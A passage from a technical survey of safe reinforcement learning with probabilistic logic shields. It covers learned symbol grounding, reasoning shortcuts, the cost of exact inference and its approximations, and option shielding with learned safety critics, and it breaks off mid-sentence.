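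Rens and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept, and they didn't use the learned formulas in a shield. The method would need changes before it could be used for shielding, because it requires a full model of how actions change the state. It also requires a formula to fit every label, so if the expert mislabels a single state, the algorithm may reject the correct rule.

### Learning the symbols during training

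*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) presents another approach, NSAM, which keeps the hand-written rules but learns the sensors while the agent trains. In Visual Sudoku, one of its test problems, the agent sees a picture of a partly filled grid and writes in one number at a time. The designer supplies the rules, such as "do not write a 1 in a row that already has one", but doesn't tell the agent which digit each image shows.

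After each move, the agent learns only whether the move broke a rule. NSAM uses this feedback to train a network that estimates how likely each description of the grid is. If the agent writes a 1 and breaks a rule, descriptions with another 1 in the same row or column become more likely. The network's output goes into a logical circuit that assigns zero probability to impossible descriptions, such as two digits in one cell. This avoids one error caused by treating sensor facts as independent.

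When acting, NSAM takes the single most likely description and forbids every action that breaks a rule under it. It is therefore a blocking shield and discards the uncertainty that a probabilistic logic shield would use. It trains the policy with the shielded policy gradient, which Huang and Ontañón had proved also works for blocking.

Han and colleagues compared NSAM with PLPG on 16 puzzle tasks. The figures are the share of training episodes with at least one violation:

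| Task | PPO | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 by 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing 8 queens | 100% | 41.6% | 1.1% |
| Placing 10 queens | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Colouring a graph, second of four | 100% | 18.7% | 0.7% |
| Visual Sudoku, 5 by 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 92% | 24.8% | 1.5% |

NSAM had fewer violations than PLPG in every task and at least as high a reward, which suggests that PLPG can do badly outside the conditions of the 2023 experiments. The comparison doesn't show that blocking beats reweighting. With correct rules and perfect sensors, PLPG would never choose a forbidden move while a permitted one was available, so its violations must come from poor sensors or from positions with no permitted move left. Han and colleagues don't describe what sensors they gave it.

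NSAM also has to break rules to learn what the symbols mean, so it offers little protection at the start of training, and early protection is one of the main reasons to use a shield. Breaking rules early is acceptable in Sudoku but not when driving a car. The designer also needs a way to detect every violation. Han and colleagues assume that the rules themselves are correct and leave wrong or unknown rules to future work.

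In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid dangerous exploration by learning from labelled photographs. Experts write rules such as "holding a sharp object close to a person is unsafe". People then label whether each scene satisfies a rule, but they don't have to label every condition in the rule. An object detector finds the objects, and a small network learns to estimate conditions such as "close to" or "pointing at a person".

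The NEUPRO system judged the safety of scenes correctly 92% of the time across seven robot tasks combined. Qwen3.5, a general image-and-text model, was correct 55% of the time, even with the rules in its prompt. With background knowledge about which objects are hard, NEUPRO also learned that holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe but holding a towel there is not.

Such a network could supply the readings for a probabilistic logic shield, but Ye and colleagues only classified still images and didn't train an agent. An accuracy of 92% is also far below that of the 2023 sensors. Ye and colleagues tested each learned condition on just five images and acknowledge that the system misses violations if an expert leaves out a rule or the detector overlooks an object.

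### Symbols that mean the wrong thing

A network that learns symbols from the outcomes of rules may also learn a reasoning shortcut, in which its symbols satisfy the rules and give the right answers but don't mean what their names suggest. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network trained only on whether the car should stop can label pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly, so testing its decisions won't reveal the mistake.

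The mistake becomes apparent when the rules change. Suppose a new rule allows an emergency vehicle to drive through a red light if there are no pedestrians. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the vehicle drives on. This matters for shields because one of their advantages is that a user can edit the rules without retraining the agent.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) proves that shortcuts affect DeepProbLog, which adds neural networks to ProbLog. Shortcuts can occur whenever the rules give the right answer from the wrong symbols. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, which let two symbols swap places without breaking any constraint.

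The printed Pacman program has such a symmetry. It rates all five actions as unsafe if there is a ghost in any of the four cells next to the agent. A network that learned only from these ratings could confuse a ghost on the left with one on the right without changing the program's output. If someone later corrected the rules to let the agent retreat, the agent might run into the ghost. Stars doesn't have this problem, because each of its four sensors affects a different move.

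An even simpler shortcut is to satisfy the rules without learning anything. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), this is a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal. PLPG's safety loss would encourage this shortcut if the sensors continued to train on it. Estimated policy safety rises whenever a hazard reading falls, so the sensors could reduce the loss most easily by reporting no hazards.

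Yang and colleagues ruled this out by training the sensors on labelled hazards and then freezing them. Labelling the symbols is also the simplest protection against the other shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues review cheaper methods, such as training on several tasks whose rules use the same symbols in different ways, but they consider it an open problem to protect reliably against shortcuts without expensive labels.

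## The cost of exact inference and of looking ahead

Even with correct rules and accurate sensors, a shield has to compute its answers fast enough to use at every step. A program that looks one step ahead takes about a hundredth of a second, but the time rises steeply with more steps because ProbLog computes exact probabilities.

### Why exact inference is hard

A query's probability is a sum over possible worlds, and each additional uncertain fact doubles the number of worlds. Four sensor facts have 16 combinations of true and false, 12 have 4,096, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need almost 13 days for 40 facts, and a shield has to repeat the calculation for every new image.

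This sum is a weighted form of model counting, which means counting the ways to make a logical formula true. The problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check. Even deciding whether a formula has any solution can be very hard, and counting the solutions would settle that too.

These results describe the worst case. Many programs have a structure that lets one calculation cover many worlds, and ProbLog looks for this structure before the agent starts to learn.

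### Compiling a small program

An appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* contains a program small enough to work through by hand, in which an agent may have a ghost on either side. Its base policy moves left with probability 0.6, moves right with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing. The sensors give a probability of 0.8 for a ghost on the left and 0.1 for one on the right. The agent crashes if it moves towards a ghost.

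The printed program has no rule for "safe", but the shields for the three games define it as not crashing. With three actions and four combinations of ghosts, there are 12 possible worlds:

| Action | No ghosts | Left ghost only | Right ghost only | Both ghosts | Total for safe worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Left | 0.108 | 0.432 (crash) | 0.012 | 0.048 (crash) | 0.12 |
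| Right | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.004 (crash) | 0.016 (crash) | 0.18 |

The safe worlds add up to a policy safety of 0.50.

A compiler reaches the same answer without listing every world. It picks something uncertain, such as the action, and works through its possible values, simplifying the rest of the program each time. If the agent does nothing, it is safe wherever the ghosts are, so four worlds merge into one. If it moves left, only the left ghost matters. The result is a short formula:

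$$P(\text{safe}) = p_{\text{nothing}} + p_{\text{left}}\,(1 - g_{\text{left}}) + p_{\text{right}}\,(1 - g_{\text{right}}) = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.50$$

Here p is the probability of an action and g the probability of a ghost. An arithmetic circuit stores such a formula as a network of additions and multiplications, and computes a result needed in several places only once. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size. The circuit's structure depends on the rules, not on the numbers, so ProbLog compiles a program once and then inserts new action probabilities and sensor readings at every step.

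A backward pass through the circuit gives the derivative of policy safety with respect to every input, again in time proportional to the circuit's size. The derivative for the left ghost is -0.6, so if that reading rises by 0.1, policy safety falls by 0.06. The derivative for the probability of moving left is 0.2, which is the action safety of that move. One forward and one backward pass therefore compute every value the shield uses. The shielded agent does nothing with probability 0.40, moves left with probability 0.24 and moves right with probability 0.36.

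Venturato explains that compilation does one slow calculation so that many later ones are fast, which helps when a program answers the same queries repeatedly. But the underlying problem is no easier, and the circuit can be exponentially large. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that compiling, storing and evaluating such a circuit can be demanding or even impossible.

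### Looking further ahead in Pacman

Yang and colleagues measured this growth in Pacman, where a shield has to anticipate moving ghosts. A program that looks h steps ahead needs a sensor for every cell within h moves of the agent, or 2h(h + 1) sensors. The last column below multiplies their evaluation time by the 600,000 steps of a training run:

| Horizon | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation | One evaluation | Return | Violations | 600,000 evaluations |
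|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 | 13 hours |
| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 | 4.6 days |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | not trained | not trained | 190 days |

Compilation happens only once and adds little to the training time, so the obstacle is evaluation. Yang and colleagues don't say why they trained no agent with the four-step program, but 190 days for a single run would be enough to explain it. They also don't say whether one evaluation covers a single state or a batch. If it covers a batch, the totals in the last column are too high.

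The two-step results match those of PLPG in the one-ghost game with perfect sensors, so the other runs probably used the same setting. PPO without a shield scored 0.92 for violations there. The one-step shield therefore prevented 11% of violations, the two-step shield 29% and the three-step shield 38%. The third step reduced violations about half as much as the second and took eight times as long to evaluate.

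### Was the large circuit necessary?

The Pacman rules have a much simpler solution than these circuits suggest. Under the printed two-step program, an action is safe if no ghost starts within two moves of the cell to which it leads. Since the program treats the sensor facts as independent, the action safety is a product over those cells:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid a) = \prod_{c \,\text{ near }\, a} (1 - g_c)$$

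Here g_c is the sensor reading for cell c. The product has 12 factors for standing still and 7 for each of the other actions. If the four-step program follows the same pattern, it needs 40 factors for standing still and 31 for each move, or 164 in total. The compiled circuit has a size of 373,676.

The compiler evidently did not use this shortcut, perhaps because the program lists each cell a ghost could pass through. Much of the steep growth in the table therefore comes from how the program was written and compiled. With perfect sensors, a simple check of each cell would be enough. More complex rules might not simplify as easily.

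A longer horizon has another problem that faster computation wouldn't solve. When a ghost is next to the agent, the two-step program rates every action as unsafe, because it assumes that the agent stands still after its first move. If the longer programs keep this assumption, a four-step shield rates every action as unsafe whenever a ghost is within three moves. The sensors reach only four cells, so the program separates good moves from bad ones only when the ghost is exactly four moves away. The agent turns away earlier, but if a ghost comes closer than that, the shield no longer helps it escape. A designer could switch to a shorter horizon when a ghost is that close.

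The assumption is difficult to replace because the policy network gives action probabilities for the current image, and the program has no future images to give it. Considering every possible sequence of moves would also require more computation, since five actions over four steps make 625 sequences.

Looking further ahead also lets sensor errors accumulate. Suppose every sensor reads 0.01 when no ghost is present. The program then calculates the safety of standing still as 0.96 with 4 sensors but only 0.67 with 40, although there is no danger.

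### Continuous actions and many objects

ProbLog shields also need a fixed list of actions. The original Car Racing game has three continuous controls: steering from -1 to 1, and an accelerator and a brake from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues reduced these to five fixed settings, so the agent can't make a gentle turn or brake while steering. Dividing each control more finely, into ten settings, would give 1,000 combinations, and the program would need rules that cover all of them.

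The reweighting formula also works for continuous actions, but policy safety then becomes an integral over all possible actions instead of a sum. Venturato describes DeepSeaProbLog, a later language that can represent continuous quantities such as positions and temperatures. The MiniHack shields do not use it, and their actions come from a fixed list of moves.

Exact inference also takes more computation as the number of objects grows. A designer can write one rule with variables, but ProbLog creates a separate copy for each combination of objects it applies to. A rule about any two vehicles that might collide needs 10 copies for 5 vehicles and 190 copies for 20. Each vehicle also adds uncertain facts, such as its position or whether it is about to turn.

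The 2023 games avoid this by attaching sensors to cells instead of objects, so a second ghost in Pacman adds no sensors or rules. This works on a small grid, but a car's surroundings would need many cells. Adding agents requires less extra computation than adding objects, since computation grows only linearly with the number of agents.

### Faster circuits

Researchers have proposed several ways to make inference more efficient, including faster evaluation, bounds, a different kind of program and sampling. Of the four examples below, they have so far used only one in a shield: KLay, which speeds up evaluation.

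*KLay* (2024) rearranges arithmetic circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate them efficiently. A program usually stores a circuit as linked nodes and visits them one at a time. KLay turns the circuit into a series of large array operations, each of which gathers the inputs for many nodes and adds or multiplies them in parallel. The same circuit can also process many states at once, which suits reinforcement learning.

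The 2023 software had plenty of room for improvement. At every horizon in the Pacman table, evaluation took roughly 70 to 90 microseconds per unit of circuit size, which fits the claim that time grows linearly with size. But a modern processor can add or multiply two numbers in about a nanosecond, so most of the time was probably software overhead, unless each evaluation covered many states. At 10 nanoseconds per unit, 600,000 evaluations of the four-step circuit would take 37 minutes instead of 190 days.

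The MiniHack shields run on KLay, but Venturato gives no timings. These shields have at most 17 sensors and provide guarantees for only one step, so they do not show whether KLay makes a longer horizon practical. Marra and colleagues point out that faster evaluation does not reduce the underlying complexity or the computation needed to build large circuits. If a fifth step made the circuit 45 times larger, as the fourth did, its size would be about 17 million.

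PLPG can also save computation by reusing the circuit's results. Since the sensors are frozen during training, the action safeties in a given state never change, so the shield can compute them once and store them for all 15 of PPO's passes over each batch. The rest of the PLPG update depends only on these values and the policy network. The inference method doesn't need to supply gradients, so designers could use a wider range of tools.

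### Stopping early with upper and lower bounds

If a program is too large to compile fully, the compiler can stop early and report what it has found. Dierckx's doctoral thesis at UCLouvain, *Rule Induction and Approximate Symbolic Guidance in Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), develops this idea in a method called LUBAC. LUBAC builds one circuit from the safe worlds found so far and another from the unsafe ones. The first circuit gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, and subtracting the second circuit's probability from 1 gives an upper bound.

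If the compiler stops after examining "nothing" and "left" in the two-ghost program, it has found safe worlds with a total probability of 0.32 and crashes with a total probability of 0.48. Policy safety must therefore lie between 0.32 and 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. Its true value is 0.50.

Bounds would suit a shield well because a shield doesn't always need exact numbers. Shielding can't make a policy less safe at a given step if the program ranks the actions correctly, so the compiler could stop once the safety ranges for different actions no longer overlap. In the example, doing nothing already has a known safety of 1, and moving left has 0.2. The safety of moving right could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the compiler would have to continue.

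Training is harder because close bounds don't guarantee good gradients. In a small example from Dierckx, the true probability is 0.652 and the bounds are 0.649 and 0.654. The true gradient for one input is -0.175, but the lower bound's gradient is +0.15, so training on it alone would push that input in the wrong direction. The upper bound's gradient is -0.35. LUBAC uses the average of the two, -0.10, which has the right sign. Dierckx proves a limit on the error of this average, but the limit doesn't always guarantee the correct sign.

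The thesis tests LUBAC by learning the probabilities in three standard Bayesian networks. These are the average errors on new queries when the compiler had 50 seconds per query:

| Network | Before learning | Lower bound only | Upper bound only | Both bounds | Exact circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munin | 0.127 | 0.036 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Pigs | 0.093 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
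| Water | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.047 |

The exact circuits did worse because the agent could learn only from queries that compiled within ten minutes, which excluded many of the harder ones. Using both bounds worked best on two of the networks, and the lower bound alone was clearly better on the third. Dierckx left neural networks out of these tests, so even LUBAC with a neural sensor is still untested.

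### Probabilities of proofs instead of worlds

*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) proves statements step by step instead of using possible worlds. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every rule the system could apply next. A statement's probability is the total probability of its successful proofs. Because proving a statement is a series of decisions, it can be treated as a Markov decision process and solved with standard methods. If the number of intermediate goals is manageable, an exact method solves each goal once and reuses the answer. Otherwise, the system uses a policy gradient to learn which steps to take.

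The exact version scales well on a common test in which a system learns to add two numbers from images of handwritten digits, given only the sum. With four digits per number, it reached 94% accuracy after 25 minutes of training, while KLay ran out of time after 24 hours. With 100 digits, it got 38% of the sums completely right after less than two hours. The competing systems that got as far as 15 digits all timed out at 100. The policy-gradient version also finished but got none of the sums right.

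DeepProofLog also handles large collections of facts. To search for proofs three steps deep in a database of family relationships, it created 12,334 copies of the rules, while other methods created 181,095.

DeepProofLog would be hard to use in a shield, however, because its probabilities describe how likely a prover is to take a step, not how likely something is to be true. Suppose two ghosts are each independently present with probability 0.5, and either one would cause a crash. The risk of a crash is 0.75, but a prover that picks one ghost at random and checks whether it is there would prove a crash only half the time.

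The system's rules also can't contain "not", which the shield programs use to define safety as the absence of a crash. A designer could have the system prove "crash" instead, but the probability it assigns to "crash" would still need to match the real risk.

### Sampling possible futures

Lennert De Smet and Gabriele Venturato, with De Raedt and Marra, developed relational neurosymbolic Markov models for sequences. The models use logical rules to describe how a situation can change from one step to the next, and neural networks can fill in parts the designer doesn't know, such as how an enemy moves.

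The model follows a limited number of sampled futures instead of every possible one. From each sampled state, it computes the exact probabilities of the next states, samples one of those states and repeats. Suppose an agent and a monster can each be in any of 100 cells, which makes 10,000 joint states. An exact update may have to consider 100 million transitions at each step, while an update with 100 samples considers at most a million. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

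Venturato reports that an earlier system, VAEL, couldn't process a single ten-step sequence on a 3 by 3 grid within six hours. The new model processed a batch of sequences on grids of up to 10 by 10 cells in about a quarter of a second.

A second experiment comes closer to what a shield has to do. The model had to predict whether enemies would kill an agent in MiniHack, given its starting position and its actions. The designers supplied the rules of the game, and a neural network learned how the enemies behave. All the training examples had one enemy, ten steps and a 10 by 10 grid. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which give deaths and survivals equal weight, so guessing would score about 50%:

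| Test | Transformer | Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 76% | 64% |
| 10 by 10 grid, 20 steps, two enemies | 16% | 57% |
| 15 by 15 grid, 10 steps, one enemy | 79% | 57% |
| 15 by 15 grid, 20 steps, two enemies | 42% | 77% |

The rules helped the model handle longer sequences and more enemies. But its best score across all the tests was 78%, which would be poor for a safety component.

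Sampling can also miss rare dangers. If one future in a thousand leads to a crash, 100 independently sampled futures will contain no crash about 90% of the time. Computing the next step exactly helps, because the calculation then includes every danger one step away from a sampled state. Sampling can still miss a danger several unlikely steps ahead.

Venturato proposes using these models in a shield that reweights each action by the probability of staying safe over many steps. The original proof that shielding never lowers policy safety would still apply, as long as that probability is exact, rather than estimated by sampling, and the agent's later behaviour matches what the model assumes.

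The thesis makes the stronger claim that the agent's chance of staying safe for the whole period would be at least as high as the one-step shield's chance of being safe now. This can't hold in general, because if every action carries a 10% risk at every step, any agent has a 90% chance of staying safe for one step but only 35% for ten.

Venturato leaves testing the proposal to future work. Ascari and colleagues have since approached long-term safety differently, by keeping the one-step program and learning the rest from experience.

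## Learning the safety of longer behaviours

Probabilistic Option Shielding, a method by Ascari and colleagues, learns how the risks of single steps add up over a whole option, so the shield can estimate the option's safety before the agent commits to it.

### A car nearing a traffic light

Suppose the car in the earlier traffic-light example is 30 metres from the green light and moving at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. It then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds. A one-step safety program allows this because the light is green and the road is clear.

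The car is now 4 metres from the light, moving at 16 metres per second, and needs 25.6 metres to stop. If the light turns red, the car will run it whichever action it takes. All actions are then equally unsafe, so the shield can't help. The shield had to act two seconds earlier, when every action still looked safe. A program that looked further ahead could have acted in time, but it would need rules for how cars and lights behave, and exact inference soon becomes too slow.

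### Options and their safety

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options, each with three parts: an initiation set (the states in which it can start), a policy for choosing single actions while it runs, and a termination condition β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s. In their example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A single action is an option that lasts one step.

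Ascari and colleagues define the safety of an option o as the expected product of the action safeties along the way:

$$S(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[x(s_0,a_0)\; x(s_1,a_1) \cdots x(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\big]$$

Here x is the action safety from the one-step program and T is the number of steps the option takes. If an option takes three steps with safeties of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95, the product is about 0.85. The expectation averages this product over all possible outcomes. Suppose that in 10% of cases a pedestrian appears and the last step has a safety of 0.10. The product in those cases is about 0.09, and the option's safety falls to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.77.

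Multiplying the steps' safeties assumes that their risks are independent once the states and actions are known, which they may not be. If a road has a 10% chance of being icy from end to end, and ice always causes a crash, each of five steps has a safety of 0.9 and the product is 0.59. The real chance of getting through is 0.9, because the road is either icy throughout or not at all. Such errors make long options look too dangerous compared with short ones.

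The shield then multiplies each option's probability by its safety and rescales the results, as the original shield does with actions. The proof that reweighting never lowers estimated safety still applies, but to one choice of option at a time.

### From single steps to whole options

The safety of an option is the safety of its first step times the safety of whatever remains:

$$S(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[x(s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,S(s',o)\big)\big]$$

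If the option ends in the next state s′, the second factor is 1 because no steps remain. If it continues, the second factor is the option's safety from s′. In the three-step example, the safety is 0.95 before the last step, 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 before the second, and 0.99 × 0.855 ≈ 0.85 at the start.

Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if every option is certain to end within some fixed number of steps, N. Applying the equation repeatedly, starting from any guesses between 0 and 1, reaches the solution in at most N rounds. This is because a guess affects the result only while the option is still running. After k rounds, two sets of guesses differ by at most their original difference times the probability that the option lasts more than k steps, which is zero once k reaches N.

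The proof needs a condition of this kind because, for an option that waits forever in a perfectly safe place, the equation reduces to S = S, which any number satisfies.

Computing the expectation requires the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't have. The system therefore learns by temporal-difference updates, which move an estimate towards a target built partly from the next estimate. A safety critic, either a table or a neural network, stores an estimate Ŝ for each state and option. After each step, the critic computes a target y and moves its estimate towards it by a fraction η:

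$$y = x(s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,\hat S(s',o)\big), \qquad \hat S(s,o) \leftarrow \hat S(s,o) + \eta\,\big(y - \hat S(s,o)\big)$$

Suppose the step has a safety of 0.9, the option continues, and the estimate for the next state is 0.8. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With an old estimate of 0.5 and η = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.522. If the option had ended with that step, the target would have been 0.9.

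An option that runs for ten steps thus provides ten updates instead of one. The theorem shows that a correct answer exists, but it assumes exact expectations, so it doesn't prove that a neural network trained on samples will find it.

Each update needs only one evaluation of the one-step program, so the method takes little computation. On a laptop, 100,000 steps on the larger of two test maps took 104 seconds with a critic trained beforehand and 156 seconds with one that learned during the run. The one-step shield took 182 seconds and PPO without a shield took 100. The 104-second figure probably excludes pretraining.

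### Two maps in LogiCity

The simulated town used in the earlier tests of penalties and cost limits comes from *LogiCity* (2024), a benchmark for systems that combine neural networks with logic. Users can choose the town's concepts, rules and other agents. Ascari and colleagues use a simple version, in which the agent observes only its coordinates and whether it is school time. Each episode has a 50% chance of taking place during school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a violation or reaches the step limit.

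| | Larger map | Smaller map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 43 by 43 | 23 by 23 |
| Pedestrians at school time | 8 | 3 |
| Military zone, always forbidden | yes | no |
| Inertia | none | 30% chance of repeating the last move |
| Step limit | 800 | 250 |

The safety program resembles the one for Stars. It has a sensor for a pedestrian in each adjacent cell, and on the larger map it has four more for the military zone. Moving into a pedestrian or the zone counts as unsafe. The four options take the agent to the next intersection to the left, right, up or down.

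Five baselines ran under the same conditions, with ten random seeds and 500,000 steps each. Plain PPO and PPO with the one-step probabilistic logic shield choose single moves. The other three choose options; one has no safety mechanism, one penalises violations, and one has a cost limit.

On the smaller map, every agent learned to reach the goal by a nearly optimal route. These are the reductions in violations that option shielding achieved:

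| Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained online |
|---|---|---|
| One-step shield on single moves | 98% | 75% |
| Options with penalties | 99% | 79% |
| Options with a cost limit | 99% | 80% |

The tuning runs for the last two baselines averaged 94 and 77 violations. If the final runs were similar, option shielding had 15 to 20 violations with an online critic and about one with a pretrained critic, while the one-step shield had 60 to 80.

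Inertia explains why the one-step shield did badly. Suppose the agent is two cells below a pedestrian and moves up. The program gives this move a safety of 1 because the next cell is empty. The agent is now directly below the pedestrian and tries to stop, but it has a 30% chance of repeating its last move and walking into them. The option critic can learn that moving up leads into the pedestrians even when they are several cells away, so the shield discourages the agent from entering that road.

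### Options or shielding?

On the larger map, option shielding with an online critic had 87% fewer violations than unshielded options and 83% fewer than options with a cost limit. With a pretrained critic, violations were close to zero. But neither agent that chose single moves ever learned to reach the goal, so this map can't show whether option shielding is safer than the one-step shield. It does help to separate the two changes:

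| Larger map | Single moves | Options |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Few violations, goal not reached | Goal reached, most violations |
| Shield | Few violations, goal not reached | Goal reached, 87% fewer violations (online critic) |

Options made the task learnable by letting the agent choose whole streets instead of single moves, which reduces the number of decisions. The military zone blocks the direct route, and the shortest path around it takes at least 78 moves. An agent that tries single moves at random will almost never find a goal that far away, and it gets no reward for getting closer. The shield then removed most of the violations that came with crossing the town.

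The comparison with the one-step shield on the smaller map changes both the shield and the kind of action, because one agent chooses moves and the other chooses options. Comparisons with the baselines that also choose options are cleaner, and they show similar reductions of 79% and 80% for the online critic. A further test could have shown how much the learned critic adds by letting an agent choose options while a one-step shield checked only the first move of each.

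These experiments also provide little evidence about how the shield handles uncertainty. Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free, so the safety of every action is 0 or 1 and the independence assumption can't cause errors. As described, the larger map has no randomness once an episode has begun, so each option from a given cell is either safe or unsafe, and with a perfect critic the shield would simply block the unsafe ones. Only inertia on the smaller map produces probabilities between 0 and 1.

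### Violations before the count begins

The near-zero figures are for agents whose critic had already learned where the dangers were. Ascari and colleagues count violations over the 500,000 steps of policy training but don't say how many occurred while they gathered the pretraining data. They point out that any policy can collect this data, because the safety of an option doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it. A random policy would presumably have collided with pedestrians many times.

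*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that this two-stage approach is in general hard to use in the real world, because the agent has no shield while it gathers the data needed to build one. The 75% reduction with an online critic is therefore the fairer figure for an agent that has to learn while it operates.

Some of these violations could be avoided during pretraining. If the program gives the next move a safety of 0, the target is 0 whatever happens afterwards, so the data collector could record that target and stop the option before making the move. This would work on the larger map, but on the smaller one inertia could still carry the agent forward.

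Learning the critic online means losing the shield's protection at the start of training. The table version starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every option, so reweighting has no effect at first. On the smaller map, the online table uses a step size of 1, so each update replaces the old estimate completely. One unlucky slip can then set an option's estimated safety to 0, and the shield will no longer choose that option from that cell. The main results use a neural critic, whose estimates never reach exactly 0.

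### What the critic can observe

Unlike the one-step program, the neural critic doesn't carry over to other maps, because its only inputs are the agent's coordinates and the school-time signal. It learns that moving up from a particular intersection is dangerous, not that pedestrians ahead make the move dangerous. If the pedestrians moved to another street, the critic would keep steering the agent away from the old one until it was retrained. A designer who edits the rules would also have to retrain the critic.

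Inertia causes a more subtle problem, because the next move depends on the last one, which the critic doesn't receive. Suppose there are pedestrians just above an intersection and the agent chooses "left". If it arrived from below, it has a 30% chance of continuing up into them. If it arrived from the right, repeating its last move also takes it left, which is harmless. The critic has to give both cases the same safety estimate, somewhere between 0.7 and 1. That estimate depends on how often the agent arrives from each side, which depends on its policy. Data from an arbitrary policy can therefore produce the wrong estimate on this map. Adding the last move to the critic's input would fix this.

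Ascari and colleagues judge the critic's accuracy from coloured maps of its safety estimates, which are low in front of the pedestrians and the military zone. They report no average or maximum error, though they could have calculated both for the smaller map. It has only 4,232 combinations of cell, school time and option, few enough to compute the exact safety of each from the simulator.

### Committing to an option

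Once an option starts, the agent follows it until it reaches the intersection or the episode ends. The shield acts only when the agent chooses an option, so it couldn't respond if someone stepped into the road halfway along, though nobody does in these tests.

Sutton and colleagues had already shown how to interrupt options. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. They proved that this never lowers the expected return and raises it if the agent ever switches. In one navigation task, an agent that followed each option to its end needed 600 steps, the same agent with interruptions needed 474, and the best possible path took 425.

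The safety critic estimates safety for every cell along the road, so it could support similar checks. But the theorem doesn't transfer directly, because a value counts all future reward, while an option's safety covers only the steps until the option ends. Finishing the last two steps of one option may look safer than starting a twenty-step option only because fewer steps are counted.

Running the original one-step shield inside each option wouldn't be enough either, because the shield only reweights the moves an option might make. If an option always makes the same move in a given cell, the shield has no other move to shift probability to, so the designer would have to add a fallback such as stopping.

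The shield assesses safety only up to the end of an option. If "drive to the crossing" ends just before the traffic light, a car that arrives too fast to stop still counts as completing the option safely. By the next choice, it is too late to stop, as it was with the one-step shield. Options delay this problem, and the length of the delay depends on where the designer ends them. All four options in these tests are hand-written, and Ascari and colleagues leave learning them safely to future work.

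### Learned and computed long-term safety

Learned critics for single actions predate this method. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a critic to predict the chance that an action leads to a later failure, then forbid actions whose predicted risk is above a chosen limit. Training starts on an easier task where failures are acceptable. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second before learning to move at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and about three times as often without the critic.

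Their critic discounts distant failures, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a certain fall ten steps away counts as a 35% risk. Option safety has no discount, so a danger near the end of an option counts as much as one at the start. Ascari and colleagues also object that the older method assumes every failure ends the episode, although a car that bumps into another can usually drive on. Their equations avoid this assumption, but their test episodes end at the first violation.

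A method that thresholds a learned estimate is also sensitive to the threshold chosen. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned safety critics with exact safety values on a simple problem. The critic from *Learning to be Safe* mostly identified the right states as safe, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold, which reweighting does not need.

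Neither approach guarantees safety while its estimates are wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their agent keeps its risk below the chosen level, but they assume an exact critic and pretraining that covered every situation the agent meets later. Option shielding has no such bound. The covariance formula for sensor errors suggests how much error is harmless. Reweighting can't make the choice of option less safe if the critic's largest error is smaller than the standard deviation of the true option safeties under the agent's policy. If the agent picks equally often between a safe street and a deadly one, the standard deviation is 0.5 and even a poor critic helps. If the two safeties are 0.90 and 0.95, errors above 0.025 can reverse the ranking.

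Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, prove a bound that includes the critic's error. Their agent has a budget for expected future cost, and a learned critic estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. When a plan would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic considers safest. Leaving out discounting, if the budget is 5, the plan would cost 8 and the safest action 2, the shield follows each half the time. The total expected cost is then at most

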